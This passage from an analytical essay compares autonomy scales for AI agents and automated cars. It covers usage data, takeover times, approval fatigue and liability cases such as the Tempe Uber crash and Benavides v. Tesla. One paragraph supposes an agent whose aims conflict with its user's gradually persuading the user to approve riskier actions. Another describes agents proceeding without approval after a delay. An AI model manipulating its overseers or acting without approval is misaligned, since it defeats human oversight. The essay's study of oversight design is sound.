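Some of these scores depend on a single setting. AutoGen's setting for human input, for example, can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user. GPT-Academic got the higher score for actions, environment and orchestration but always consulted its user. A single autonomy level would hide that combination, which matters to anyone deciding whether to install it.

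Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the raters agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.64 overall, 0.65 for the human in the loop and only 0.30 for actions. Developers can write their own tools or add other frameworks, so it is hard to tell everything an agent can do from its code.

Reading code is most useful for finding the permissions a developer has built in. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, so whoever sets the defaults has a lot of influence over other people's agents. One exception was Composio, a platform for building agents, which consistently ran code outside the protective container.

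Code shows much less about how an agent is used. Even on the "always" setting, an agent may continue after a delay if nobody replies. One agent may talk to the user while several others work out of sight. Some of the ten applications were platforms on which users build their own agents and choose how much autonomy to give them. Cihon and colleagues also couldn't settle whether an agent that asks only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click. The code also doesn't show whether the person understands what they are approving.

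### How long agents run between human inputs

Developers can directly observe how people use their agents, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026. Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

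Turn length rose smoothly across model releases. If capability alone determined it, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic concluded that people give its models less autonomy than the models can handle, and called the gap a "deployment overhang".

The smooth trend is decent evidence that use and capability differ, but the size of the gap is much less certain. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks of nearly five hours about half the time. Anthropic contrasted its longest turns with this estimate but acknowledges that the five hours is how long a person would need. A fast model might do that work in 40 minutes, in which case a 40-minute turn would leave no autonomy unused. Turns also get shorter when a model speeds up or splits the work among several agents, even if its user supervises it no more closely.

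Counting actions avoids the problem of speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and some led to more than 100. An AI classifier attributed about 70% of the decisions about what to do to the user, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A scale that gives each agent one level has no obvious place for this division.

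How autonomously an agent works also depends partly on how well the user knows the task. A prompt from someone the classifier rated a novice at the task led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. A gap remained after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value and the model family. The study left out non-interactive sessions, which are a substantial share of activity and probably include much of the least supervised work.

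Hours of agent work are a poor guide to autonomy, as OpenAI's data show. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of people using OpenAI's Codex agent ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Within the company, users at the 99th percentile regularly generated over 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to two and a half agents working around the clock, according to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*. Those hours could come from a few agents left alone all day or from dozens that kept stopping for instructions.

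Records of human help are more informative. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI was describing a system that works under human direction, so its claim that the system can do several days' work does not imply that it can do even one day's work unaided.

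By October, agents at OpenAI were completing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. The rate was 79% for monitoring AI model training and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so a rater who looked at only one of those jobs would misjudge the other.

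### ExxonMobil's two ratings

ExxonMobil has made the fullest attempt to stop mixing these measures. Its framework, *Separating Capability from Permission*, rates capability from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. A separate rating covers what the company allows:

- **A1, "hands on":** a person calls the agent for one small task at a time.
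- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent advises, and a person does everything else.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, a way to undo it or some other protection against harm.
- **A4, "mind on":** a person sets the goal and the limits but doesn't approve individual steps.
- **A5, "mind off":** people only set policies.

Reviewers first rate the capability of the whole system, because several simple agents can do together what none could do alone. That rating caps the allowed level, so a C4 system cannot go above A4. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether anyone can undo it, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign before anyone deploys it.

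ExxonMobil's main example is a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. One agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes parts of the work to four others, which can detect gaps, find the cause in job logs, and start a repair. Each of the four is C3, but the whole system is C4 because it can plan and coordinate all the steps.

The company runs the system at A3. An unchecked repair job could corrupt other data that depends on it, so a supervisor approves consequential actions and can reverse them. A permanent log and limits on repeated actions support the supervisor. The company could also run the system at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, and switch between the two levels without rating the system's capability again.

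A second system, at C3, helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. ExxonMobil keeps it at A2 because a wrong decision about equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is in a well.

These examples show that a capable agent can have limited permission, and a reviewer can see the reason for each limit. But the framework separates only two of the four measures. The allowed levels also rise in breadth, from a single task at A1 to a whole organisation at A5, so an agent that does one small job with no supervision doesn't fit any level. ExxonMobil also writes that a less capable system may sometimes have more freedom within a narrow scope, yet its table caps C1 systems at A1. A simple spam filter that recognises patterns and moves messages all day would break that rule. The framework also sets out how a supervisor should behave at A3 but doesn't measure what supervisors do.

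The two deployments show that ExxonMobil could apply the framework. The company says they also demonstrate that the framework is effective in managing risk, but it reports no comparison with systems rated another way and no count of errors prevented.

It is also unknown whether independent raters would reach the same answers. ExxonMobil wants criteria clear enough for different reviewers to agree, but leaves the study of how their judgements vary to future work. Disagreement seems likely, since the company itself describes the oilfield system as C3 with some signs of C4. It rates the data system A3 partly because repairs are reversible, but warns that a bad repair could introduce errors nobody notices, so another reviewer might reasonably choose A2.

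Cihon and colleagues' raters agreed least about actions, the attribute closest to capability, even though they were looking at the same code. In a fair test of ExxonMobil's approach, several teams would independently rate the same agents from the same documents, once on a single scale and once on the two separate scales. If the teams agreed no more on the separate scales than on the single one, companies would still have clearer words for discussing an agent, but two companies might mean different things by "C4, A3".

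## Checking whether a person can take over in time

ExxonMobil lets its data-repair system act because a supervisor can approve or reverse what it does. This supervision protects the data only if the supervisor reacts before a bad repair spreads. Any scale that relies on a person depends on a similar assumption, and checking it requires knowing how long the person needs to respond and how long they have.

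### The five steps of a handoff

Suppose a driver is watching a film in a Level 3 car on a motorway when the car signals that it can't deal with a blocked lane ahead. The driver has to notice the signal, look up at the road, understand what is happening, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act, which includes getting their hands back on the wheel and a foot on the pedal.

At 130 km/h a car travels about 36 metres a second, so a ten-second warning covers about 361 metres. If the driver has to stop before the blockage, hard braking on a dry road takes about 93 of those metres (assuming the car slows by 7 metres per second every second). The driver therefore has to start braking within about 7.4 seconds, and the first four steps have to fit into that time.

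An agent's user goes through the same steps. They notice a message, open the agent's log, read what it has done, decide whether it should go on, and then reply or stop it. If the agent keeps working at two actions a second while the user reads for 90 seconds, it completes another 180 actions. Those figures are assumed, and the pace is probably high for a coding agent. Anthropic's averages for Claude Code, which come from two different samples, suggest a pace closer to one action every five seconds. At that pace, the agent would still complete 18 actions while the user reads.

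### How quickly drivers take over

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of the 520 average times, one for each group and set of conditions, was 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels about 98 metres in that time.

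Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks differed so much. In one experiment, people who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. In another, people given a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. They had less reason to hurry, which is why Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so quickly.

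To find out what makes people slower, they compared conditions within the same experiment, where everything else stayed the same:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time to respond instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic on the road* | 0.49 seconds longer |
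| A visual task, such as watching a film, with hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| A request to take over, instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The phone result matters most for Level 3, because Level 3 is meant to let drivers do other things. A driver who is holding a phone has to put it down before they can steer. Takeovers also averaged 2.80 seconds in studies of Level 3 and above, compared with 2.14 seconds at Level 2, where the driver is already supposed to be watching.

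The figures are averages for groups, and Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the team, warn in the slide presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals could have taken much longer. Ten seconds therefore doesn't reliably leave seven to spare, and crashes come from the slow end of the range. Response times also tended to vary more where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so the conditions that slow people down also make them less predictable.

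The measure also stops at the first touch of the controls, so someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane has a fast takeover time. Earlier reviews that considered how well people took over arrived at longer times. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies that concluded anything under seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and a review of 17 studies that concluded ten seconds seemed adequate.

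Real drivers may be slower still. Almost all the experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. People took over one second faster the second time, but the owner of a reliable car might go months without being asked to take over, so the first attempt is the better guide. Many of the papers didn't report how drowsy the participants were or how long the car had been driving itself, though both probably affect the result.

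*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a smaller pooled analysis of 51 studies, also links alerts to much shorter takeover times, with a reduction of 65%. But it links heavier traffic to shorter times, while Zhang and colleagues found longer ones. Traffic may make people hurry but also give them more to take in, and the pooled numbers can't separate the two effects.

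These studies suggest that ten seconds is enough for most people to get their hands on the wheel. Level 3 needs nearly everyone to be driving safely at motorway speed by then, which the studies don't establish. A carmaker would have to test for that directly, using distracted people who aren't expecting a request to take over, and report results for the slowest drivers as well as the average.

### When the machine is usually right

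At Level 2, the car may give no warning, because the driver is supposed to see the problem first. Automation complacency, the decline in a person's attention when a machine usually gets things right, makes this harder. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, which summarises a September 2026 *New York Times* report, quotes Guy Mangiamele, who runs a company that tests cars. He praised Tesla's progress but expected its system to get something wrong eventually, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. At 60 miles an hour, a driver would have to watch for about eight to 17 hours to catch that mistake. If the system made mistakes a tenth as often, the driver would have to stay ready for ten times as long.

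Laboratory research suggests the same. The pooled analysis of 18 studies that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised, by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely when the machine chose actions rather than only analysing information. Jamieson and Skraaning's objections make the analysis an unreliable guide to the size of the effect for professionals, though its direction is plausible.

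Some drivers use partial automation to make up for their own limitations. Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night, told the *New York Times* that her car had stopped her from hitting a pedestrian. But Level 2 still requires her to spot whatever the car misses, and she can't do that well in the dark.

Anecdotes of either kind can't show whether partial automation makes driving safer overall. We would need to compare crash rates for comparable journeys with and without it, but US crash reports don't include the miles driven, as Koopman has complained.

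### Kyle Shanahan's crash

A driver may also be wrong about whether the machine is driving. This is called mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which functions the machine is performing. A crash in July 2026 looks like an example. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers American football team, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, for years. According to Carscoops, he told reporters that he had wrongly assumed it was on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car drifted into oncoming traffic, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion.

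The reports conflict on whether the car was on Autopilot. In TMZ's *Kyle Shanahan Says Tesla Was on Autopilot When He Crashed* (2026), Shanahan claims that Autopilot was on when he took his eyes off the road. TMZ may have been repeating what he believed at the time, but only the car's own records could confirm whether Autopilot was on. In ESPN's *Kyle Shanahan says car crash was his fault, accident report was wrong* (2026), he also says that the police collision report wrongly blamed the other driver.

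The two versions call for different remedies. If the system was off, Shanahan needed a clearer signal that he was steering, and better automation would not have helped. If it was on, the car failed to stay in its lane while he was looking at the floor, which is a case of complacency. He said that at 20 miles an hour on Autopilot he had "zero worries". Complacency and mode confusion can also occur together, because someone who has stopped worrying about the system has less reason to check that it is on.

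J3016 labels don't help with this. Shanahan's car was at Level 2 when the feature was on and Level 0 when it was off, and he needed to know which at that moment. A buyer who reads "Level 2" in a brochure doesn't learn how clearly the dashboard shows the change.

### What Level 3 leaves open

Level 3 should reduce the problem of constant watching, but SAE simply expects the person to respond in time when the car issues a request to intervene. Thomas Sheridan, who helped write the 1978 scale, thought this was not enough. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) worked out mathematically the best design for this request. They concluded that a Level 3 system with the best possible request is no longer merely "conditional driving automation", so SAE's definition is incomplete and its list is missing at least one level.

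The gap is easiest to see when nobody responds to a request to take over. One car might keep driving for a few seconds and then disengage, while another might slow down, switch on its hazard lights and stop in its lane. The second car relies on the person much less, yet J3016 puts both at Level 3 because it makes the automatic stop optional at that level.

In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, Koopman (2021) accepts that a car sold as Level 2 or 3 might be safe, but thinks one that did only what J3016 requires probably would not be. At Level 2, the standard calls driver monitoring useful but doesn't require it. Koopman would add monitoring that is effective in practice, because drivers become complacent. He declines to name a technology, because in 2021 he thought nobody yet had enough evidence from ordinary driving.

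Koopman objects that Level 3 requires too little warning. When the automated system fails, J3016 requires only a few seconds' notice. When another part of the vehicle has an "evident" failure, the car may give no warning. His example is a wheel coming off in fast rush-hour traffic. An engineer would call that evident, and a person absorbed in a video game might feel the thump, but the car would probably hit something before they could look up and steer. Some drivers don't notice even slow failures, such as a flat tyre.

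He offers several ways to fix this:

- **Keep the person alert.** The car monitors whether the person is ready, and ideally warns them about every kind of failure. This is harder than at Level 2 because they have even less to do.
- **Make stopping safe enough.** The car works only where a stop in its lane is an acceptable risk, such as a slow traffic jam. It detects every failure relevant to driving and always stops if it can't pull over, even when the driver is asleep.
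- **Build a Level 4 system.** The car always reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, so nobody has to take over in time.

The second approach resembles an existing standard for automated lane keeping in traffic jams, which gives the driver ten seconds to take over. At 60 km/h, the highest speed the standard allows, the car travels 167 metres in that time, less than half as far as it would at 130 km/h.

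Koopman is arguing about a bare minimum, which manufacturers may well exceed, as Mercedes did. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that if the driver never responded to Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system, the car braked to a standstill with its hazard lights on. Koopman's argument still holds against treating the label as proof of safety, because a buyer can't tell from "Level 3" whether a car will do this.

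### Mercedes and BMW step back from Level 3

In 2026 both German companies that had put Level 3 on sale withdrew it from their flagship cars. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the updated S-Class would have a "Level 2++" system in the United States instead of a new version of Drive Pilot. BMW left its Level 3 system out of the updated 7 Series, citing weak demand (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). BMW is still developing the technology, and Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade report from November, describes both companies' departure from Level 3 as temporary.

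Drive Pilot was expensive and rarely usable. It cost German buyers between €5,000 and €9,000 and American customers $2,500 a year, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). EVMagz reported that in the United States it worked only on selected motorways in California and Nevada, in good weather and behind another vehicle, and that drivers had ten seconds to resume control. EVMagz also cites the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which said it was dropped because of high costs, technical complexity and limited demand.

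None of these accounts attributes the decision to accidents or to drivers failing to take over, so the retreat isn't evidence that Level 3 was dangerous. But the handoff did contribute to the weak demand. heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* explains that too few customers wanted a system that worked only up to 95 km/h and might require them to take over within seconds. A driver who has to be ready that quickly can watch a film but can't sleep, and may not think the system is worth several thousand euros.

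Mercedes's plans are less clear. In June 2026, Georges Massing of Mercedes told a trade publication that "we are not giving up on Level 3" (Dickmann, 2026) and promised a better version within a few years that would work at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather. In November, 凤凰网 reported that the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, had told journalists that Mercedes planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with cars in production after 2030. Burzer's statement is more recent but reached 凤凰网 through a repost, whereas Massing's is first-hand. Mercedes may have changed its plans, or the repost may have simplified what Burzer said.

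A faster version would make the handoff harder. A car travels about 264 metres in ten seconds at 95 km/h, so to give the same warning at 130 km/h, it would have to recognise trouble almost 100 metres further away. If the sensors can't do that, the driver gets less time.

Other companies are making similar choices. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, has shelved its Level 3 system because of cost, technical challenges and doubts about demand, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

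This move down a level doesn't remove the problem of taking over in time, and in one respect it makes the driver's job harder. The replacement systems handle city streets, junctions and traffic lights, but the driver has to watch throughout. A Mercedes customer who used to get a ten-second warning in a traffic jam must now spot the car's mistakes unaided, in more complicated places.

### The case for Level 3

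One clear advantage of Level 3 over advanced Level 2 systems is that it doesn't require a person to concentrate for hours on a machine that hardly ever fails. Within narrow limits, such as a slow motorway jam where the car reliably stops if nobody responds, asking a person to take over when prompted seems more realistic than asking for constant supervision. Massing said customer feedback on Drive Pilot had been very positive and people mainly wanted it to do more, though a company's summary of its own feedback isn't strong evidence.

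SAE-China, the Chinese auto industry's engineering society, defends Level 3 as a necessary stage. According to Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026), the society's deputy secretary-general, Zheng Yali, argues that cars sold at Level 3 would collect the data on rare situations that Level 4 needs. Regulators would gain experience with rules and liability before cars stopped needing a driver, and the public would get used to cars driving themselves. Five Chinese manufacturers, including BYD and NIO, have begun testing Level 3 systems.

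Chinese companies disagree about whether Level 3 can be skipped. Huawei says nobody can skip it, while the carmaker XPENG and the software company DeepRoute want to go directly to Level 4. SAE-China accepts that robotaxis, delivery vehicles, and vehicles in mines and ports can do without Level 3, and insists on it only for cars sold to the public.

Zheng's reasons are about how to reach Level 4, not whether a distracted person can take over safely in the meantime. The argument about public habits may count against Level 3, because a driver used to the car driving itself is likely to be slower to take back control. The argument about data is better, but a company can also collect data from supervised cars and robotaxis.

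China's rules are more reassuring than Zheng's argument. They require the car to reduce the risk if nobody responds, and reportedly also require it to monitor the person. These requirements address two of Koopman's complaints, provided the monitoring works and the car has somewhere safe to stop. A Level 3 car that meets them is easier to defend than one that only fits SAE's definition.

### Many agents can simply pause

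Pausing is often an agent's equivalent of a minimal risk condition, and it has almost no downside. An agent that has drafted half a report can wait until Monday, whereas a car that stops in the middle of a motorway creates a new danger. If the agent in the earlier example paused while the user read, it would take none of the 180 actions. This ability to pause is the biggest advantage agents have over cars, and designers lose it when they let an agent continue during a review.

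Pausing can sometimes cause harm. An agent may have taken money from one account without yet paying it into another, or updated half the records in a database that customers are using. It may be defending a network against an attack that continues while it waits. These cases are closer to the half-clipped artery in surgery. The agent needs to finish the step, reverse it or leave things in some other stable state, and its developer has to decide which before the problem occurs.

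Understanding the situation is usually harder with an agent than with a car. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, such as other cars, the lanes and the weather. An agent's user has to work out from a screen or a log what the agent did, perhaps over several hours and in files the user has never opened. The longer the agent has worked alone, the more there is to read. The user may also be able to stop the agent but not take over from it, because they can't do the job themselves, for example when the agent has written a program in a language they don't know.

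People who run several agents at once, as some Codex users do, also have to divide their attention. If two agents need an answer at the same time, one will get it late, which is risky unless that agent pauses in the meantime.

People who use agents can also experience mode confusion. Someone who turned off Claude Code's approval requests yesterday and forgot may start a risky job today expecting to be asked first. A permanent on-screen label, "acting without approval," would help more than a level number in the product's documentation.

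### Approvals and interruptions

An approval step makes the agent wait for as long as the person needs, but this solves the timing problem only if the person reads the request. Feng and colleagues list careless approval, or "rubber stamping", as an open question for their Level 4, where the user is an approver. They worry that disengaged users will agree to things they didn't intend. They also raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions.

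Another question on their list is how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. An agent may do something harmful without permission if it asks too rarely, but if it asks about everything, the important request arrives among dozens of trivial ones, when the person is already used to saying yes.

In Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code, new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

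Anthropic's explanation is that as people gain experience, they stop checking each action and step in when something looks wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise an agent whose actions are easy to undo. But instead of approving each action, the user then has to notice problems unprompted, much like a driver who switches from a car that signals when to take over to one they must watch. The higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users haven't stopped paying attention, but it might also mean that they give the agent harder work, which goes wrong more often.

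Neither figure shows how often people approve a request without reading it. In the automatic sessions nobody was asked, and in the others the log records the same click whether or not the person read the command. Developers could learn more by recording how long each request was open. A person who approves a 40-line script after one second has not read it, though someone who leaves it open for a minute may have been doing something else.

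Interruption rates also don't measure how well reviewers catch errors, because nobody knows how many errors they missed. A company could measure this by planting errors. If it hid 20 harmless but clearly wrong requests among 400 real ones and a reviewer stopped 12, the reviewer's detection rate would be 60% in those conditions. The company should repeat the test late in the day and after several weeks of near-perfect work by the agent, since complacency takes time to develop. It should also count how many good requests the reviewer rejected, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 20 planted errors.

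### What the agent scales specify

To judge whether a handoff will work, a buyer needs to know how much warning the person gets, what information the agent hands over, and what the agent does if nobody answers. Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's controls in more detail than other agent scales do, but it leaves much of the handoff design to the developer.

| Feng and colleagues' level | How the user can step in | What the user can see | If the user doesn't answer |
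|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Already in charge | Their own work and the agent's suggestions | The agent doesn't act |
| 2, collaborator | Take over the work at any time | The agent's progress and shared documents | Not specified |
| 3, consultant | Pause the agent or request changes | The plan and a document to comment on | Not specified |
| 4, approver | Approve, reject or supply what is missing | The plan, for information | Not specified |
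| 5, observer | Switch the agent off | A log of its activity | The agent never asks and carries on |

None of the levels specifies how much warning a user gets before having to take over. At Level 2, where the user is most likely to take over, Feng and colleagues ask how to make the handoff smooth but leave the question open. Their Level 4 example covers a user who has no key for an analysis tool, but not one who has gone home and doesn't answer. At Level 5, the off-switch helps only if somebody is reading the log, and they leave open what monitoring would tell the user when to press it.

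Other scales define parts of the handoff. At Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.2, the principal must stay alert, but the agent doesn't have to warn them. ExxonMobil comes closest to requiring a safe default, through the protections it demands at A3. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 requires notice in time for the person to object, but it doesn't specify how early, and the system proceeds if the person doesn't respond.

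Developers can get this wrong even when a setting sounds strict. Under AutoGen's "always" setting, an agent may carry on after a delay if the supervisor hasn't responded. That is convenient for a web search, but it also means a payment can go through without approval while the supervisor is at lunch.

A developer could supply the missing details for any particular agent in a few lines. For example, the developer could state that an invoice agent waits up to two working days for an answer and shows the invoice, the matching order and the reason for its doubt. The statement could add that if nobody replies, the agent leaves the bill unpaid and alerts a second person. A buyer could test these statements by sending the agent a suspicious invoice and ignoring its messages.

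## Deciding who is responsible when control is shared

Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster while its supervisor is at lunch. The firm could blame the supervisor, the manager who set the agent's limits, the company that built the agent or the developer of its AI model. An autonomy level helps show what each of them was supposed to do, but it doesn't settle who is legally liable for the loss, because courts ask different questions.

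Interface explains in its brief on agents that a negligence claim depends on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care and so caused a harm they could have foreseen. Under strict liability, which usually covers especially dangerous activities, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective. Two carmakers selling Level 2 features could therefore face different verdicts after similar crashes if one had done more to keep its drivers attentive.

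### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) applied the idea to blame. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when they are blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, although pilots recover from a stall by pushing it down. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action set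 off the alarm. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor because of icing, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes but objects that the rules left nobody else to blame. Under certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so only the pilot can have failed if the handoff then goes wrong. SAE's Level 3 creates the same risk, because a car can meet the definition by issuing a takeover request that a distracted person is unlikely to handle well.

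When deciding who is responsible, the information operators had matters as much as the time they had to act. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, and the one they relied on was misleading, but early headlines blamed human error.

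The concept of a moral crumple zone doesn't fit every accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated to the operator that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident.

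She writes about public blame rather than legal liability, though she thinks the first influences the second. For instance, people may not use their legal rights if they believe an accident was their own fault. Anyone who applies her term has to show that the person had little control, not just that they were blamed.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the automated system. Most of the times below come from the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The second and fourth come from Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019).

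- **5.6 seconds before impact:** the system detected Herzberg, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
- **1.2 seconds:** the system determined that it could neither stop in time nor steer round her.
- **About 1 second:** Vasquez looked back at the road. She had been looking towards her phone.
- **0.2 seconds:** the car sounded an alarm.
- **0.02 seconds:** Vasquez began to steer.

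The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, a speed at which it covers about 3.5 metres in 0.2 seconds, so nobody could have responded to that alarm. Uber had also designed the system not to use emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable and to rely on the operator instead. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes without fully replacing them.

Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone allows. She would be a clear example of one if the alarm had been her only chance to act, but her job was to watch the road for the whole trip. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip.

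Uber also had control, and much more time to use it. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or supervised its operators effectively. The car already had a camera pointing at the driver's seat, so Uber could have checked the recordings from earlier trips. It could also have left the Volvo's safety systems on, as it did after the crash. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk as factors.

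Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the crash. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Elish's idea fits this outcome better than it fits the crash itself. Vasquez was partly to blame, but she was the only one convicted, even though Uber could also have prevented the death.

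These outcomes don't contradict each other, because the NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign fault. US law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The report therefore doesn't decide the legal responsibility of Vasquez, whose conduct it listed under "probable cause," or of Uber, whose conduct it listed as "contributing."

The car's level would have been a poor guide for either purpose. Under J3016, a supervised prototype can count as Level 4, but in Tempe it was Vasquez's job to take over if the automation failed.

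### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reported. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to be supervising it, and he would have been held wholly responsible if the level alone determined blame.

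According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation. These sums are Tesla's share, which implies total compensation of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, so Tesla owes almost $243 million despite bearing a third of the fault. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence had "more than supported" it.

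The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- a way to stop drivers using Autopilot on roads like the one where the crash happened
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

J3016 requires none of these at Level 2. The verdict shows that a jury can find a car defective even when its feature meets the definition of its level.

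Tesla has appealed the verdict, and four business groups ask the appeals court to reverse it in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say that McGee was steering and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver assistance, and that the plaintiffs identified no car in 2019 that would have prevented the crash. They also warn that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false stops, which could lead to rear-end collisions.

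The point about the accelerator is serious because McGee was partly driving the car as well as failing to supervise it. That also makes him a poor example of a moral crumple zone. The argument from what other cars offered is weaker. According to the brief itself, one of Florida's tests for a defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The court judges that design by the technical knowledge of the time, and a design can be feasible before most manufacturers adopt it.

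Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to throw out the judgment. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

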